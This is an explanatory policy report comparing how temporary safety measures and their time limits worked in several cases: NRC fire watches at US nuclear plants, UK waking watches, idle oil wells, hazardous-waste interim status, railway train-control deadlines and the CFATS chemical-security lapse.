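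The NRC took even longer to respond to problems with a second wrap, Hemyc. It ran small-scale tests in 1993 and called the results inconclusive, although the Inspector General later reported that Hemyc had failed. The agency began a larger test programme in 2001 and issued guidance on corrective action in 2006, 13 years after the first tests. According to an NRC fact sheet, one test showed that the outer covering could shrink and open the joints, which might expose the cables to the fire. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Fire Protection*, the NRC explains that it needed the time for research and that other defences, such as sprinklers and backup systems, kept the plants safe in the meantime.

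### What a fire watch can and cannot do

Fire watches covered many of these gaps. After the Browns Ferry fire, a review group had recommended temporary protection wherever fire equipment was out of action, and the NRC wrote this into plants' fire protection programmes. Brookhaven National Laboratory recounts this history in *Compensatory and Alternative Regulatory Measures for Nuclear Power Plant Fire Protection (CARMEN-FIRE)*, a reference work it prepared for the NRC in 2015.

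A continuous fire watch stays in one place, while a roving watch makes rounds, often once an hour. The guards learn to look for fire hazards as well as fires, so they may notice things a smoke detector can't, such as an oily rag beside a hot pipe.

That makes a continuous watch a reasonable substitute for a broken smoke detector, but a poor one for a fire wrap, which is supposed to keep cables working while a fire burns around them. Even if a guard raises the alarm at once, the cables are unprotected until the fire brigade arrives and puts the fire out. A roving watch also leaves the area empty between rounds.

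The NRC recognises this limitation. According to the NRC reference work, a fire watch alone would typically not be enough if the fault could prevent a safe shutdown during a fire. The operator should then supplement or replace the fire watch with another measure, such as temporary seals, portable fire suppression, or a procedure for shutting the reactor down by other means. The operator can generally choose this measure without prior NRC approval if it documents why the measure is adequate.

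Plants also relied on *operator manual actions*, in which a worker goes to a valve or pump and operates it by hand if a fire has disabled its controls. Staff at one site told GAO that it had 584 of these, all approved by the NRC. At another site, workers would have to complete more than 20 within 25 minutes to shut down safely.

### The 2008 audit

GAO's auditors visited 10 of the country's 65 nuclear sites, covering 20 of its 104 reactors. They chose the sites for variety rather than at random, so their findings don't show how common each problem was across the industry.

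At one reactor, staff had used fire watches for more than five years instead of replacing faulty seals around openings in fire barriers. This case doesn't seem to fit the NRC's explanation, in its answers to common questions, that long-running measures resulted from disputes about how to interpret the fire rules rather than from degraded or failed equipment. Some of the measures did result from such disputes, but a faulty seal sounds like failed equipment.

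The rules required operators to identify and correct faults promptly. They did not specify how long an operator could rely on a compensatory measure, and GAO found no provision that compelled a repair. Under guidance from 1997, the NRC would consider enforcement unless an operator made the repair at the first available opportunity or justified a longer schedule. In practice, that opportunity is usually the next refuelling shutdown. Because there was no fixed deadline, inspectors who thought a repair was late had to argue each case individually.

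The NRC also had no central list of the measures. Its resident inspectors, who work at the plants, told GAO that they read the operator's records every day and always knew which measures were in place. Regional offices sometimes reviewed this information, but headquarters rarely did. So an inspector could know about a five-year fire watch at one plant while nobody at the agency knew how many others there were.

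GAO recommended that the NRC define how long a temporary measure could last, identify those that had lasted longer, assess their importance to safety, and set deadlines for ending them. The NRC called the audit accurate and complete but didn't comment on the recommendations at first. In April 2009 it told a senator that adequate compensatory measures give comparable protection "regardless of how long" operators use them, according to the NRC's compilation of the correspondence. GAO concluded in its *Nuclear Safety* recommendations tracker that the NRC had in essence disagreed with it about a limit. The NRC did complete a database of exemptions from the fire rules in December 2009.

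### Counting the measures that lasted

The NRC also agreed to track long-running measures. From 2009, it and the industry institute EPRI collected data on those in place for more than 18 months. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), a follow-up to the first audit, reported that more areas within plants relied on these long-term measures in December 2011 than in June.

NRC officials attributed the long-term compensatory measures to the risk of several fire-induced malfunctions at once, although they had not done an analysis to confirm this. A fire can short-circuit cables so that pumps start or valves open by themselves. Operators had planned for these malfunctions one at a time, but industry tests in 2001 showed that several could happen almost at once. Plants were using compensatory measures while they dealt with this problem, and the NRC had given them until November 2012 to finish.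 In April 2012, officials expected the number of long-term measures to fall after that deadline. By August they were no longer sure, because a planned request for information might reveal more work.

The increase does not necessarily show neglect, because a plant that looks harder for faults will find more of them, and each may need a fire watch. The count also covered only plants staying under the 1980 rules, not those moving to newer, risk-based rules. NRC officials had told GAO in 2008 that some measures at the plants changing rules could remain until the move was complete. The total across all US plants could therefore have been higher, and it could have fallen over the same period.

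The 18-month threshold was used only for counting, so nothing happened to a measure that passed it. Brookhaven's 2015 reference work went a little further, stating that operators should restore a faulty fire protection feature within 18 months of discovering the fault "unless properly justified". That would be a soft limit if it were binding, but reports in this series are not legal requirements.

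### The petition for a maximum duration

On 1 May 2017, David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists and Paul Gunter of the campaign group Beyond Nuclear petitioned the NRC for a binding rule on which compensatory measures operators could use, under what conditions, and for how long.

Lochbaum (2017), in *Ad Hoc Fire Protection at Nuclear Plants Not Good Enough*, listed 12 reactors at seven plants that, by his account, met neither the 1980 rules nor the risk-based alternative of 2004. He wrote that some reactors had used compensatory measures for decades. His list can't be used to extend the 2011 count because it covers reactors, not areas within plants, and gives no dates. He also reported a senior NRC manager's estimate that fire accounts for about half of the risk of core damage at a typical reactor, even one that meets the fire rules.

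The NRC refused the petition in April 2020. NRC's *Fire Protection Compensatory Measures* (2020) sets out its reasons under three headings.

The petitioners argued that the NRC could not enforce its expectations for compensatory measures because they were only guidance. Their main example was the Waterford plant in Louisiana. In November 1995, NRC inspectors found that staff there had rewritten the procedure for a continuous fire watch. The plant sent a guard past every 15 to 20 minutes instead of keeping someone in the area at all times. The petitioners said that the NRC took no enforcement action.

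The NRC agreed that guidance isn't enforceable, but pointed out that each reactor's licence requires the operator to carry out its approved fire protection programme. An operator that doesn't provide a fire watch the programme calls for therefore violates its licence. This is a good answer in principle, but the agency did not explain why the licence had led to no action at Waterford, if the petitioners' account is right. Because the new arrangement kept the old name, anyone who checked only whether the plant had a "continuous fire watch" would have found one in the records.

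The petitioners said that the guidance was unclear, and that neither inspectors nor operators could tell from it how long a measure could reasonably stay in place. The NRC replied that each plant's programme states which measures it requires, and gave several reasons for not setting a maximum duration.

One was that its guidance already calls for prompt repair, on a timescale that depends on how much the fault matters to safety. This is the same system that had allowed the five-year fire watch. A limit based on safety importance could still be a fixed time, as the completion times for pumps and valves are.

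The NRC also said that most of the long-running measures belonged to two groups. Some covered known problems for which it had temporarily relaxed enforcement, and the deadline for fixing those had passed. Others were at plants moving to the risk-based rules, where each licence contained a date for full compliance. In both groups, the agency would consider enforcement against an operator that missed its deadline. This seems to be the strongest part of the reply, because many of the measures did have an end date in practice. But it also weakens the case against a general limit, since the NRC had itself set deadlines for the faults that had lasted longest.

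Finally, the agency acknowledged that some measures had been in place for an extended period but said that this "does not introduce a safety concern". It cited *defence in depth*, the principle of using several layers of protection so that safety never depends on only one. Plants still worked to prevent fires, put them out quickly, and protect the equipment needed for shutdown. Inspectors also knew about the measures and checked a sample of them.

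Defence in depth is a good reason to let a reactor run for a while with one layer weakened. The length of time still matters unless the temporary measure is as good as the one it replaces, because the added risk builds up for as long as the layer stays weak. Suppose using a fire watch in place of a sound wrap raises the frequency of core damage by 1 in 10 million a year. Over five years, that adds a 1 in 2 million chance of core damage, which is half the limit the NRC applies to a single outage when an operator wants a longer completion time. If the increase is 1 in a million a year, the added risk over five years is five times that limit.

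In *Denial of Petition for Rulemaking on Fire Protection Compensatory Measures*, Doane (2019), then the NRC's executive director for operations, told the commissioners that completed evaluations had not indicated an appreciable increase in risk, though she gave no figures. She wrote that the measures "need not be time-limited", but conceded that long reliance on them was "not ideal". She also wrote that operators had since corrected the faults behind most of the long-term measures. The published refusal, issued nine months later, was less direct about duration and contains neither quoted phrase. As for the faults, the NRC said there only that it would consider enforcement where they remained.

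The petitioners objected that the public could contest the fire rules of 1980 and 2004 but had no say over the measures that plants used instead. The NRC replied that it had held a public meeting on its main fire protection guidance in 2009 and answered 97 comments. The public could therefore comment on the general guidance, but not on whether a nearby plant should rely on a fire watch for a sixth year.

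The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, opposed the petition. Commenters who opposed it argued that the petitioners' own list of incident reports showed operators starting fire watches when they should, and the NRC agreed. But the petition was largely about ending fire watches on time, not starting them.

### Ending a measure without a repair

An operator can end a fire watch by repairing the barrier or by showing that the plant doesn't need it. In the second case, the records no longer list the fault, even though the barrier hasn't changed.

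The older way to do this is an *exemption*. The NRC excuses an operator from part of a rule if the operator shows that its existing or alternative protection is as safe as what that part requires. By 2001 the agency had granted more than 900 exemptions from the fire rules, many of them for manual actions. It also granted exemptions for the fire wraps. In 2012, operators at four of six plants that were staying under the 1980 rules told GAO that they still had deficient wrap but had resolved the problem through approved modifications or exemptions.

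Suppose a faulty wrap protects cables in a room that contains almost nothing combustible. The operator documents this, the NRC grants an exemption, and the hourly patrol stops the next day. The cables still have the faulty wrap, and now no one patrols the room. Whether this is acceptable depends entirely on whether the analysis of the room is right.

The newer way is to adopt the risk-based rules that the NRC introduced in 2004. The operator models how fires could start and spread and calculates which areas contribute most to the risk. By 2012, the operators of 47 reactors had chosen this approach. NRC officials told GAO in 2008 that many compensatory measures addressed faults that added little risk, so plants could drop them after switching to these rules.

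Both routes have a strong engineering case. About half of US plants had already been built or nearly finished when the 1980 rules took effect, and the NRC says that full compliance would sometimes have meant rebuilding for a negligible gain in safety. The required distance of 20 feet is the same whether a room is full of oil or nearly empty. A plant that spends money on an unimportant wall has less to spend on more dangerous rooms.

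The risk-based route also led to physical improvements, which are a good reason to end a fire watch. One plant that GAO visited was building a separate control facility from which staff could shut down its reactors if a fire disabled the main circuits. Another had installed devices near its degraded wrap that can detect overheating cables before smoke or flame appears.

The first objection concerns the quality of the analysis. Serious fires at nuclear plants are rare, so the models have little data, and experts told GAO that human error in a fire is hard to model. NRC officials said they preferred barriers over human action because barriers are more reliable. An NRC commissioner said the resulting mix of exemptions and undocumented practices was neither the most transparent nor the safest way to handle fire protection.

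The move to risk-based rules could also reward operators for delaying repairs. The NRC did not automatically treat fire faults as violations while a plant was making the move, which took the two pilot plants more than five years. An operator that had put off replacing its wrap could keep the fire watch for several more years and perhaps avoid the replacement. EPRI reported that industry specialists saw faulty fire protection and compensatory measures as a "high-priority cost-saving opportunity". Fire watches cost money, so operators had a reason to end them, but they could do so with a successful analysis instead of a new wrap.

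In March 2005, the NRC proposed allowing some manual actions without individual exemptions if the area had automatic fire detection and suppression. Operators objected that the equipment would cost too much, up to $12 million at one reactor. NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, objected that the proposal would remove the public's chance to challenge each exemption and would abandon the NRC's 1998 orders on Thermo-Lag. The NRC withdrew the proposal a year later and told plants to obtain exemptions or modify their equipment by March 2009.

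Ending a measure through analysis seems justified when the operator would have had a convincing case on the day the fault appeared, but it is harder to trust when the case appears only after years of delay. The NRC could have made this easier to judge by publishing how long each long-running measure lasted and whether it ended in a repair, an exemption or a new calculation, but its 2009 database covered only the exemptions.

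### Decades without a serious fire

NRC officials and industry representatives told GAO in 2012 that no fire since Browns Ferry had threatened a US reactor's ability to shut down safely. Operators reported 152 fires between January 1995 and November 2011. Most of the fires up to 2007 either broke out in areas that don't affect shutdown or happened while the reactor was shut down for refuelling.

This record is evidence that the plants were not in constant danger, but it is too short to show whether the long fire watches were safe. About 100 reactors over those 17 years amount to about 1,700 reactor-years of operation. If the chance of a fire that threatened safe shutdown had been 1 in 1,000 per reactor each year, there would have been about an 18 per cent chance of seeing none. The regulator's limits on added risk are much lower than 1 in 1,000 a year. Only some reactors had long-running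 measures, so the record for those reactors is shorter and even less informative.

Some temporary measures at US nuclear plants lasted for years, even though the plants had a duty to repair promptly and inspectors were on site every day. It is harder to say how much a fixed limit would have helped, because all US plants were under the same duty and none had a fixed limit to allow a comparison. The November 2012 deadline for dealing with multiple malfunctions is a partial test. Of the six operators that GAO interviewed, four expected to meet it, one had to wait for a later maintenance shutdown, and the other thought it might need until 2014.

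In the early 1990s, a hard limit on fire watches would also have forced the NRC to choose between shutting down many reactors at once, extending the limit, and granting exemptions even faster than it did. Thermo-Lag was in use across the industry, and operators could not replace it all within a few months.

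## Evidence from cases that had a time limit

The fire watches at US reactors had no time limit, but limits of some kind applied to patrols in English blocks of flats, idle US oil and gas wells, US hazardous-waste sites, and US railways that lacked automatic braking. Comparing them requires knowing, in each case, what the limit was, what happened when it passed, who enforced it, how many measures outlasted it, and what else could explain the result.

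### Waking watches in blocks of flats

Before the Grenfell Tower fire, a waking watch typically covered a building such as a hotel whose fire alarm had failed. Repairing an alarm is usually quick, but replacing a tower's cladding can take years.

In October 2020, the National Fire Chiefs Council (NFCC) defined "short-term" in the third edition of its guidance. NFCC's *Simultaneous Evacuation Guidance FAQs* give the definition as "no longer than 12 months". They say the council added it because measures that everyone had expected to be brief were still in place, and leaseholders, who own their flats but usually don't control the building, were paying for them. The Fire Industry Association's *Simultaneous Evacuation* (2020) reports that the council's chair, Roy Wilsher, also asked for regular reviews of existing arrangements.

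The 12 months in the definition are the time an owner has to plan the building's repairs, not a limit on how long patrols can run. The same edition defined "temporary" by purpose, as a measure that protects residents while repairs are under way. It set no time limit, so a patrol could run for ten years and still count as temporary.

Dorset & Wiltshire Fire and Rescue Service reasoned this way when asked how many buildings in its area had a permanent waking watch. It replied that five had a patrol, all because of their cladding, but that any such patrol was "deemed temporary in nature", so none of the five was permanent (*Waking watches*, 2021). Under that definition, the number of permanent patrols will always be zero.

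The fourth edition, in August 2022, came closer to a real limit. Except in exceptional circumstances, NFCC expected owners to replace a patrol with something more sustainable, such as a common fire alarm, within six months. That period ran from the day somebody identified the need to change the evacuation strategy, so an owner couldn't restart it by hiring a different patrol company.

Even so, the guidance is only advice, and nothing happens when the time limit expires unless the fire service is willing to close the building. This limit is weaker than the one on pressure reductions in US gas pipelines, where an operator that misses the deadline must at least notify the regulator.

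### What the patrols cost, and who paid

The high cost of patrols gave owners a reason to replace them even without a deadline. MHCLG's *Building Safety Programme* (2021) reports prices that the UK housing ministry collected between June and September 2020. The median cost across 71 buildings was £11,361 a month per building. The mean was £17,897, because costs at a few buildings were far higher than at the rest. The ministry got its figures from managing agents, fire services, leaseholder groups and others, not from a random sample, so they may not be typical of the country.

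One person on duty day and night costs about £10,200 a month at the median rate of £13.99 an hour. MHCLG calculated that a single patroller would cost more than the average alarm system within three to seven months, depending on the hourly rate. An alarm company quoted £96,000 for a wired system at one London site with four blocks and 191 flats. The site needed two patrollers in each block, and at all three quoted rates the patrol would have cost more than £96,000 within six weeks.

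The alarm was better than patrols and, after a few months, cheaper, yet patrols continued. One likely reason is that the people paying often couldn't order the alarm. Some private leaseholders were paying up to £840 a month each, according to Inside Housing's *Dangerous buildings protected by ‘waking watches’ have seen 300 fires since Grenfell*. A building owner who passes the whole bill on to leaseholders loses nothing by waiting, unlike a pipeline operator running at reduced pressure.

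That can't be the whole explanation, because councils also paid for patrols, and some of those lasted days or weeks while others lasted years. Southampton used patrols at eight blocks for five weeks in early 2018, and Folkestone & Hythe used one for ten days. But Slough ran two from June 2017 to December 2019, and Camden spent £10.2 million on patrols at nine towers over the same period. The council figures don't show why some patrols ended so much sooner. Perhaps the buildings with short patrols had a fault that was simple to repair.

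### How long the patrols lasted

Inside Housing also gathered the best available figures on duration, through freedom of information requests to fire authorities in February and March 2020. The replies, together with a figure from a Greater Manchester report, covered 420 buildings. Outside London, they give usable start dates for 37 buildings. Patrols at seven of the 37 had already lasted more than a year, and two of those seven had started in June 2017, the month of the Grenfell fire.

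Seven out of 37 is a poor estimate of how often patrols overran. The survey counted only patrols that were still running, so it missed those that had already ended and can't show how much longer the ones it counted went on. It has no durations for London, which had 289 of the 420 buildings. It also predates the 12-month definition by about seven months and describes the problem that led to it. Nobody seems to have published a comparable survey since.

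London's running count, which is often used to fill this gap, covers buildings with a *simultaneous evacuation* strategy, in which everybody leaves at once instead of staying put. Such a building might have a patrol or a common alarm, as London Fire Brigade (2021) explained when the total passed 1,000, so the count doesn't show how many buildings have patrols. Reports often blur this distinction. Inside Housing's *Number of London buildings with evacuation policy in place triples to 900* describes the buildings in one line as having interim evacuation strategies and in another as having waking watches.

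The count rose from 682 in February 2021 to 1,053 that September (London Assembly, *Waking Watches*, 2021) and had reached 1,099 by June 2022 (London Assembly, *1 in 4 unsafe London buildings have non-cladding related safety issues*, 2022). In 2024 a senior fire officer put it at 1,300 (BBC, *Billions spent on cladding removal after Grenfell*). It had risen to 1,448 by June 2025 (BBC, *More flats have fire safety defects, brigade warns*), and the newest figure, for mid-May 2026, is 1,653 (Mercer, *Terrorism, wildfires and battery blazes*).

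The count can rise even if nobody misses a deadline. Suppose inspectors find 50 dangerous buildings a month and owners repair each one in a year. The list will settle at 600. If inspectors then find 100 a month, it will grow to 1,200, although every owner still takes a year. Weihermuller, in *Simultaneous evacuation strategies in London*, attributes the rise between 2021 and 2024 to the discovery of more buildings with defects, and this also seems to explain the latest increase.

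Judging by the counts, hundreds of buildings have probably been on the list for years. If none had stayed for more than a year, almost all of the 1,448 buildings listed in June 2025 would have left by May 2026 and about 1,600 others would have replaced them, which would require implausibly fast repairs. One building listed for years was Petworth Court in Wembley, where the landlord changed the evacuation strategy in 2019. The building still had its cladding when it caught fire more than four years later, according to Inside Housing's *MP accuses Octavia of ignoring concerns months before fire*. The fire damaged half of the outside and the whole roof. Residents began leaving under the changed strategy, firefighters helped them, and no injuries were reported, so the temporary arrangement apparently worked.

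### From a patrol to an alarm

Actual patrols may have become less common while London's list grew. Essex had six in early 2020, and Essex County Fire & Rescue Service's *Building with a Waking Watch* (2024) gives the number as three that August. A drop of three in one county is weak evidence, and the guidance isn't the only possible cause. The government also paid for alarms, with £35 million in its first fund and another £47.6 million in later rounds, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. By August 2022 the money had helped more than 300 buildings, and over 200 of them had installed an alarm, according to NFCC. If patrols did become shorter after 2020, the grants explain it at least as well as the definition does.

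An owner who installs an alarm has met the six-month limit, but the cladding is still on the building. The NFCC guidance says that the alarm is also an interim measure and that owners shouldn't treat it as a long-term alternative to repair. It expects a repair plan within 12 months but sets no deadline for the repair itself. The Tarn Lane approver solved a similar problem by tying the limit to the missing safeguard.

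Alarms can also fail. In September 2026, a fire on the 17th floor of Neutron Tower in Poplar, east London, killed a man. The 22-storey building was awaiting remediation and had an alarm because residents could no longer safely stay in their flats during a fire. According to *A fire in Poplar* (Apps, 2026), the alarm appears not to have sounded. Investigators haven't yet established why, or whether a working alarm would have saved him. Apps, a journalist who has covered building safety since Grenfell, could not recall an earlier fatal fire in a building with such serious known defects.

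A deadline for the permanent repair would have faced other obstacles. Many owners and leaseholders could not agree on who should pay, or did not have the money. The government had announced £5.1 billion for cladding by 2022, but two years later work had finished or begun on only 58 per cent of the 500 London buildings in the funding schemes, according to the BBC. The fire officer it interviewed said that some of those responsible had the money but were still not acting fast enough. Cladding money also doesn't cover every defect. Of the 1,329 London buildings in a breakdown reported by Fire Safety Matters' *Tall buildings in London continue to present risks*, 315 had faults in the internal walls, floors or doors meant to contain a fire.

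### Wells that companies abandoned "temporarily"

When an oil or gas well stops being useful, its owner has to plug it permanently with cement to prevent leaks. An owner that thinks it may use the well again can seal it temporarily instead, which US regulators call *temporary abandonment*. Permanent plugging costs money and brings in none, so owners always have an incentive to think they may use the well again.

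For decades, the Bureau of Land Management limited how long a company could leave a well on federal land temporarily abandoned, but did not cap the number of times the company could renew. A company could leave a well in this state for 30 days without approval. After that, it needed an official's approval, which could last up to 12 months. The official could then approve further delays of up to 12 months each if the company justified them. A company with a plausible plan could therefore, in principle, renew every year for 20 years without breaking the rule.

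A company that wanted to abandon an offshore well temporarily had to present a plan to reuse or plug it within a year. In 2010, a few months after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the Associated Press found that companies routinely got around this requirement in the Gulf of Mexico, where more than 1,000 wells had been in temporary abandonment for over a decade.

Companies must also plug their offshore wells within a year after the lease ends, and the regulator expects them to deal with long-idle wells on active leases. In January 2024, GAO reported that more than 2,700 wells and 500 platforms in the Gulf were overdue for decommissioning as of June 2023, and that the offshore regulator was not enforcing its deadlines effectively. These findings show that a binding deadline alone does not ensure that companies plug their wells. The well count includes wells never formally placed in temporary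 abandonment, so it does not measure how many temporary seals outlasted their approval.

The reason is probably that the owner of an idle well loses no income when the deadline passes. If the permission for Tarn Lane's tank expires, the plant stops earning £30,000 a day, but an idle well is already shut down and earning nothing. The deadline affects the company only if the regulator acts, by fining it, refusing it new leases, or paying for the plugging and recovering the cost. Some owners had gone bankrupt by the time the work was due. A fine would not have helped with those wells, although a large enough deposit at the start might have.

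### The hazardous-waste sites that lost interim status

In 1976, Congress made it illegal to run a hazardous-waste site without a permit. Thousands of sites were already operating, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not examine them all before the permit system took effect in November 1980. Existing sites therefore received *interim status*. Owners had to notify the agency, file the short first part of a permit application and follow basic rules, which for land disposal included testing the groundwater. They could then operate as if they had a permit until the EPA decided on the full application. Interim status had no end date, so owners who expected a refusal had no reason to hurry the agency.

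Congress eventually set a time limit on interim status for *land disposal* sites, a category that includes landfills, waste piles and open ponds. Under a law of 8 November 1984, their interim status would end one year later unless the owner submitted the full permit application and certified that the site met the rules on groundwater monitoring and on money set aside for closure and accidents. Otherwise, the permission ended without the EPA having to order it.

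Of roughly 1,500 land disposal sites, about a third qualified to keep their interim status, which had run for five years without an end date. Around 1,000 lost it on the same day and had to stop taking waste. Some owners carried on illegally, and the government had to take them to court.

The law separated owners who could certify compliance from those who couldn't, which is not quite the same as separating safe sites from dangerous ones, so this shouldn't be counted as 1,000 repairs. Insurers were withdrawing from pollution cover in the mid-1980s, so an owner could fail just because nobody would sell the required policy. Other owners may have decided that a small pond behind a factory wasn't worth the cost of a permit.

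The waste also stayed where it was. A site that lost interim status had 15 days to submit a closure plan. If the owner left waste in the ground, the rules required a cover over it and, normally, 30 years of maintenance and groundwater monitoring. The site lost its fee income when it stopped taking new waste, and its owner had just shown that money or monitoring was a problem. Ending the permission for a storage tank makes it safe within hours because staff can empty it, but ending the permission for a landfill only stops the hazard from growing.

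Sites that qualified kept their interim status, with no fixed end date, until the EPA ruled on their applications. Congress gave the agency until November 1988 to rule. The strict deadline applied to filing and certifying, and owners who did both kept interim status for up to three more years, or longer if the EPA was late.

### Automatic braking on American railways

On 12 September 2008, a commuter train in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The next month, Congress passed a law requiring *positive train control* on main lines carrying passengers or the most toxic chemicals. The system brakes a train automatically if the driver is about to pass a stop signal or is going too fast for a curve. The railways had until 31 December 2015 to install it.

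This case fits the pattern less well than the others because the railways kept relying on ordinary signals and attentive drivers, as they had for a century, rather than introducing a stopgap. But after 2008 the law treated those measures as inadequate and allowed them only until a set date, so the railways were in much the same position as an operator with a temporary measure.

By the autumn of 2015, most railways were far from finished. Several warned Congress that they would stop carrying passengers and toxic chemicals from 1 January, because running those trains would be illegal. Stopping would have stranded commuters and cut off supplies of chlorine, which cities use to treat drinking water. At the end of October, Congress moved the deadline to 31 December 2018.

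The approaching shutdown had put officials under the expected pressure, and they gave way. But Congress wrote stricter terms the second time. A railway could get up to two more years only if it had installed all the equipment, acquired the radio frequencies it needed, trained its staff and begun running the system on part of its network. An inspector can check whether a locomotive has a radio, just as one can check whether Tarn Lane's new trip has arrived.

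Most railways used the extra time. On 29 December 2020, two days before the last possible date, the Federal Railroad Administration announced that the system was working on all 57,536 miles of route that required it.

On 18 December 2017, during the five-year delay, an Amtrak passenger train near DuPont, Washington, entered a curve with a 30 mph limit at nearly 80 mph and derailed, killing three people. The NTSB concluded that positive train control would have prevented the accident. The original deadline would have made it unlawful for that train to carry passengers without the system.

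On the other hand, the 2015 date may never have been realistic. Locomotives from one railway often run on another's track, so each company's equipment had to work with every other company's. The industry also had to develop much of that equipment after the law passed. Rushing the work might have produced a system that braked at the wrong moment or not at all.

The railways probably would not have finished by 2020 without a deadline. They had long argued that the system would cost far more than the accidents it prevented, and the regulator's estimates of costs and benefits largely supported them. Congress imposed the order and the deadline in the same law, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Public grants and loans also helped the commuter lines, and each new crash made another extension harder to defend.

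### Comparing hard and soft limits

| | Waking watches | Temporarily abandoned wells | Waste sites with interim status | Positive train control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Six months to leave the patrol (2022 guidance), and 12 months to form a repair plan | On federal land, approvals of up to 12 months with no cap on their number | 8 November 1985 | End of 2015, then 2018, then 2020 at the latest |
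| Default on expiry | The patrol continues | The well stays as it is, and the company may be in breach | The site must stop taking waste | The railway may not lawfully run the trains concerned |
| Who enforced it | Nobody directly, though a fire service can close a dangerous building | The land and offshore regulators, weakly in the Gulf | The EPA and the courts | The railway regulator, after Congress had moved the date |
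| How many outlasted it | Unknown | More than 2,700 Gulf wells overdue in 2023, not all temporarily abandoned | Some illegal operators, and the sites that qualified for more time | Most railways missed 2015, and the regulator reported full coverage by the end of 2020 |
| What else could explain the result | Grants for alarms, disputes over who pays, newly found defects | Low income from old wells, bankrupt owners | Collapse of the insurance market, cost of permits | Public money, crashes, technical difficulty |

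At first sight, the table supports hard limits. The waste sites and the railways, where the law would stop the activity, changed much more than the flats and the wells, where missing a date had no automatic effect. One would also expect this from the incentives. The wells are especially informative because their deadlines were legally binding. They suggest that a legal deadline achieves little if the operator loses nothing by missing it.

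But the comparison is much weaker than it looks. These cases are not a random sample. They are well known partly because something dramatic happened, and a limit that operators quietly met or officials quietly extended would be less likely to attract an audit or a news report. The comparison also covers only four cases, which differ in almost every other way as well as in the type of limit.

The harder problem is that legislators choose where to set a hard limit, and they are more willing to set one when operators can comply or when the country can do without those that can't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of owners in one industry could finish a repair within a year, but only 30 per cent in another. Knowing this, the legislature sets a hard limit in the first industry and a soft one in the second. A year later, 80 per cent of owners under the hard limit have finished,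 compared with 30 per cent under the soft one, even if neither limit made anybody work faster.

Something like this probably happened here. Other landfills could take the waste from a closed site for a fee, but nobody had spare homes for the residents of a thousand London buildings. A hard limit on evacuation strategies would have either gone unenforced or forced people out with nowhere to go. The railways fall between these two cases. Congress set a hard limit, then extended it after finding that the country couldn't do without the trains.

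There is no known controlled study of these time limits, and no known systematic study of how often regulators refuse renewals or whether a second renewal makes a third more likely. A true experiment is hard to imagine, because a regulator would have to choose at random which dangerous plants get a deadline. Regulators could come closer to one using records they already hold. For example, if a rule sets a deadline only for faults found after a certain day, an analyst can compare repair times for faults found just before and just after that day. A cluster of repairs in the last week before the deadline would also suggest that the deadline prompted them, though not that the repairs were sound.

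The railway case offers one such sign. The industry missed its first deadline by years but finished two days before the final one. By then, Congress had made extra time conditional on work that an inspector could see, and the law allowed no extension past the final deadline. Congress could still have passed another law to extend it, as it did in 2015. By 2020, however, the railways had bought and installed the equipment, so finishing was easier than asking for more time.

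## When the end date removes the protection

From the end of 2020, American railways could not legally run certain trains without automatic braking. If Congress had instead made the duty to install the brakes expire on that date, the railways could have escaped it by waiting. Some safety laws do impose duties that expire, including the law that protected US chemical plants against terrorists.

### The chemical plants

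After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials feared that terrorists might steal dangerous chemicals or blow up a plant to release toxic gas. In October 2006, Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security interim authority to regulate security at high-risk sites. The authority was due to end after three years, which gave Congress time to write a fuller law. The department's rules, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), took effect in 2007.

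The rules applied to sites holding certain quantities of any of about 300 chemicals, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *DHS Says Congress Should Restore Chemicals Program*. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which later ran the programme, screened more than 40,000 sites and classed about 3,200 as high-risk. Owners of high-risk sites had to write a security plan, carry it out and admit inspectors. They also had to submit the names of people with access to the chemicals, so CISA could check them against a terrorist watchlist.

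Congress took eight years to pass the fuller law. Until then, it extended the interim authority mainly through budget laws. The December 2014 law authorised the programme for four years, and in January 2019 Congress added 15 months. One supporter of that extension told the House that he wanted a long-term law to "provide certainty to industry", according to a transcript in Vote Smart's archive of politicians' speeches. The next extension lasted about three months, and the one after that ran until 27 July 2023.

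That month, the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for two more years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). The Senate can pass a bill quickly only if no senator objects, and Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reported that Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. The day before the deadline, a supporter complained in a speech, also kept by Vote Smart, that the dispute was over "a completely unrelated bill about the inside workings of Congress". The Senate left for its recess, and the programme lapsed on 28 July.

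CISA could no longer require owners to report their chemicals or follow their security plans. Each month it had been making about 160 inspections and checking about 9,000 names, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Lapse Impacts* (2023). More than a third of the inspections had found security gaps, according to CISA staff in HSToday's *CFATS Expiration*. At those rates, CISA would have made about 6,000 more inspections by the end of September 2026 and found gaps in over 2,000 of them. The roughly 100 inspectors moved to a voluntary programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*.

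These figures come from an agency that wanted its programme back, and they count missed checks rather than attacks. Presumably almost nobody on the unchecked lists had any link to terrorism. The fences and cameras also stayed up on 28 July, although CFATS no longer required anyone to maintain them. But companies can't run the watchlist check themselves, because only the government holds the list.

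The regulated companies didn't want the lapse. The chemical distributors' association complained that it left them to face security threats "on their own", according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. The programme ended because a bill with overwhelming support in the House ran out of time in the Senate, not because Congress had reviewed the programme and found it inadequate or because industry had lobbied against it.

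CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* reports that the programme was still lapsed three years later and largely blames that one objection. The objection explains the missed deadline better than the length of the lapse, because Senate leaders can bring a bill to a vote over an objection if they are willing to spend several days on it. After the end date passed, no further deadline forced them to spend that time.

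### End dates for energy rules

In April 2025, President Trump ordered energy regulators to put end dates in their own rules. The order, the White House's *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy*, covers ten agencies and bureaus, including the NRC, the Department of Energy and the Army Corps of Engineers. It sets out this procedure:

1. By 30 September 2025, each agency puts a *conditional sunset date* in its existing energy rules, one year after the change takes effect. New rules get a date no more than five years ahead.
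2. Before the date arrives, the agency invites the public to comment on the rule's costs and benefits.
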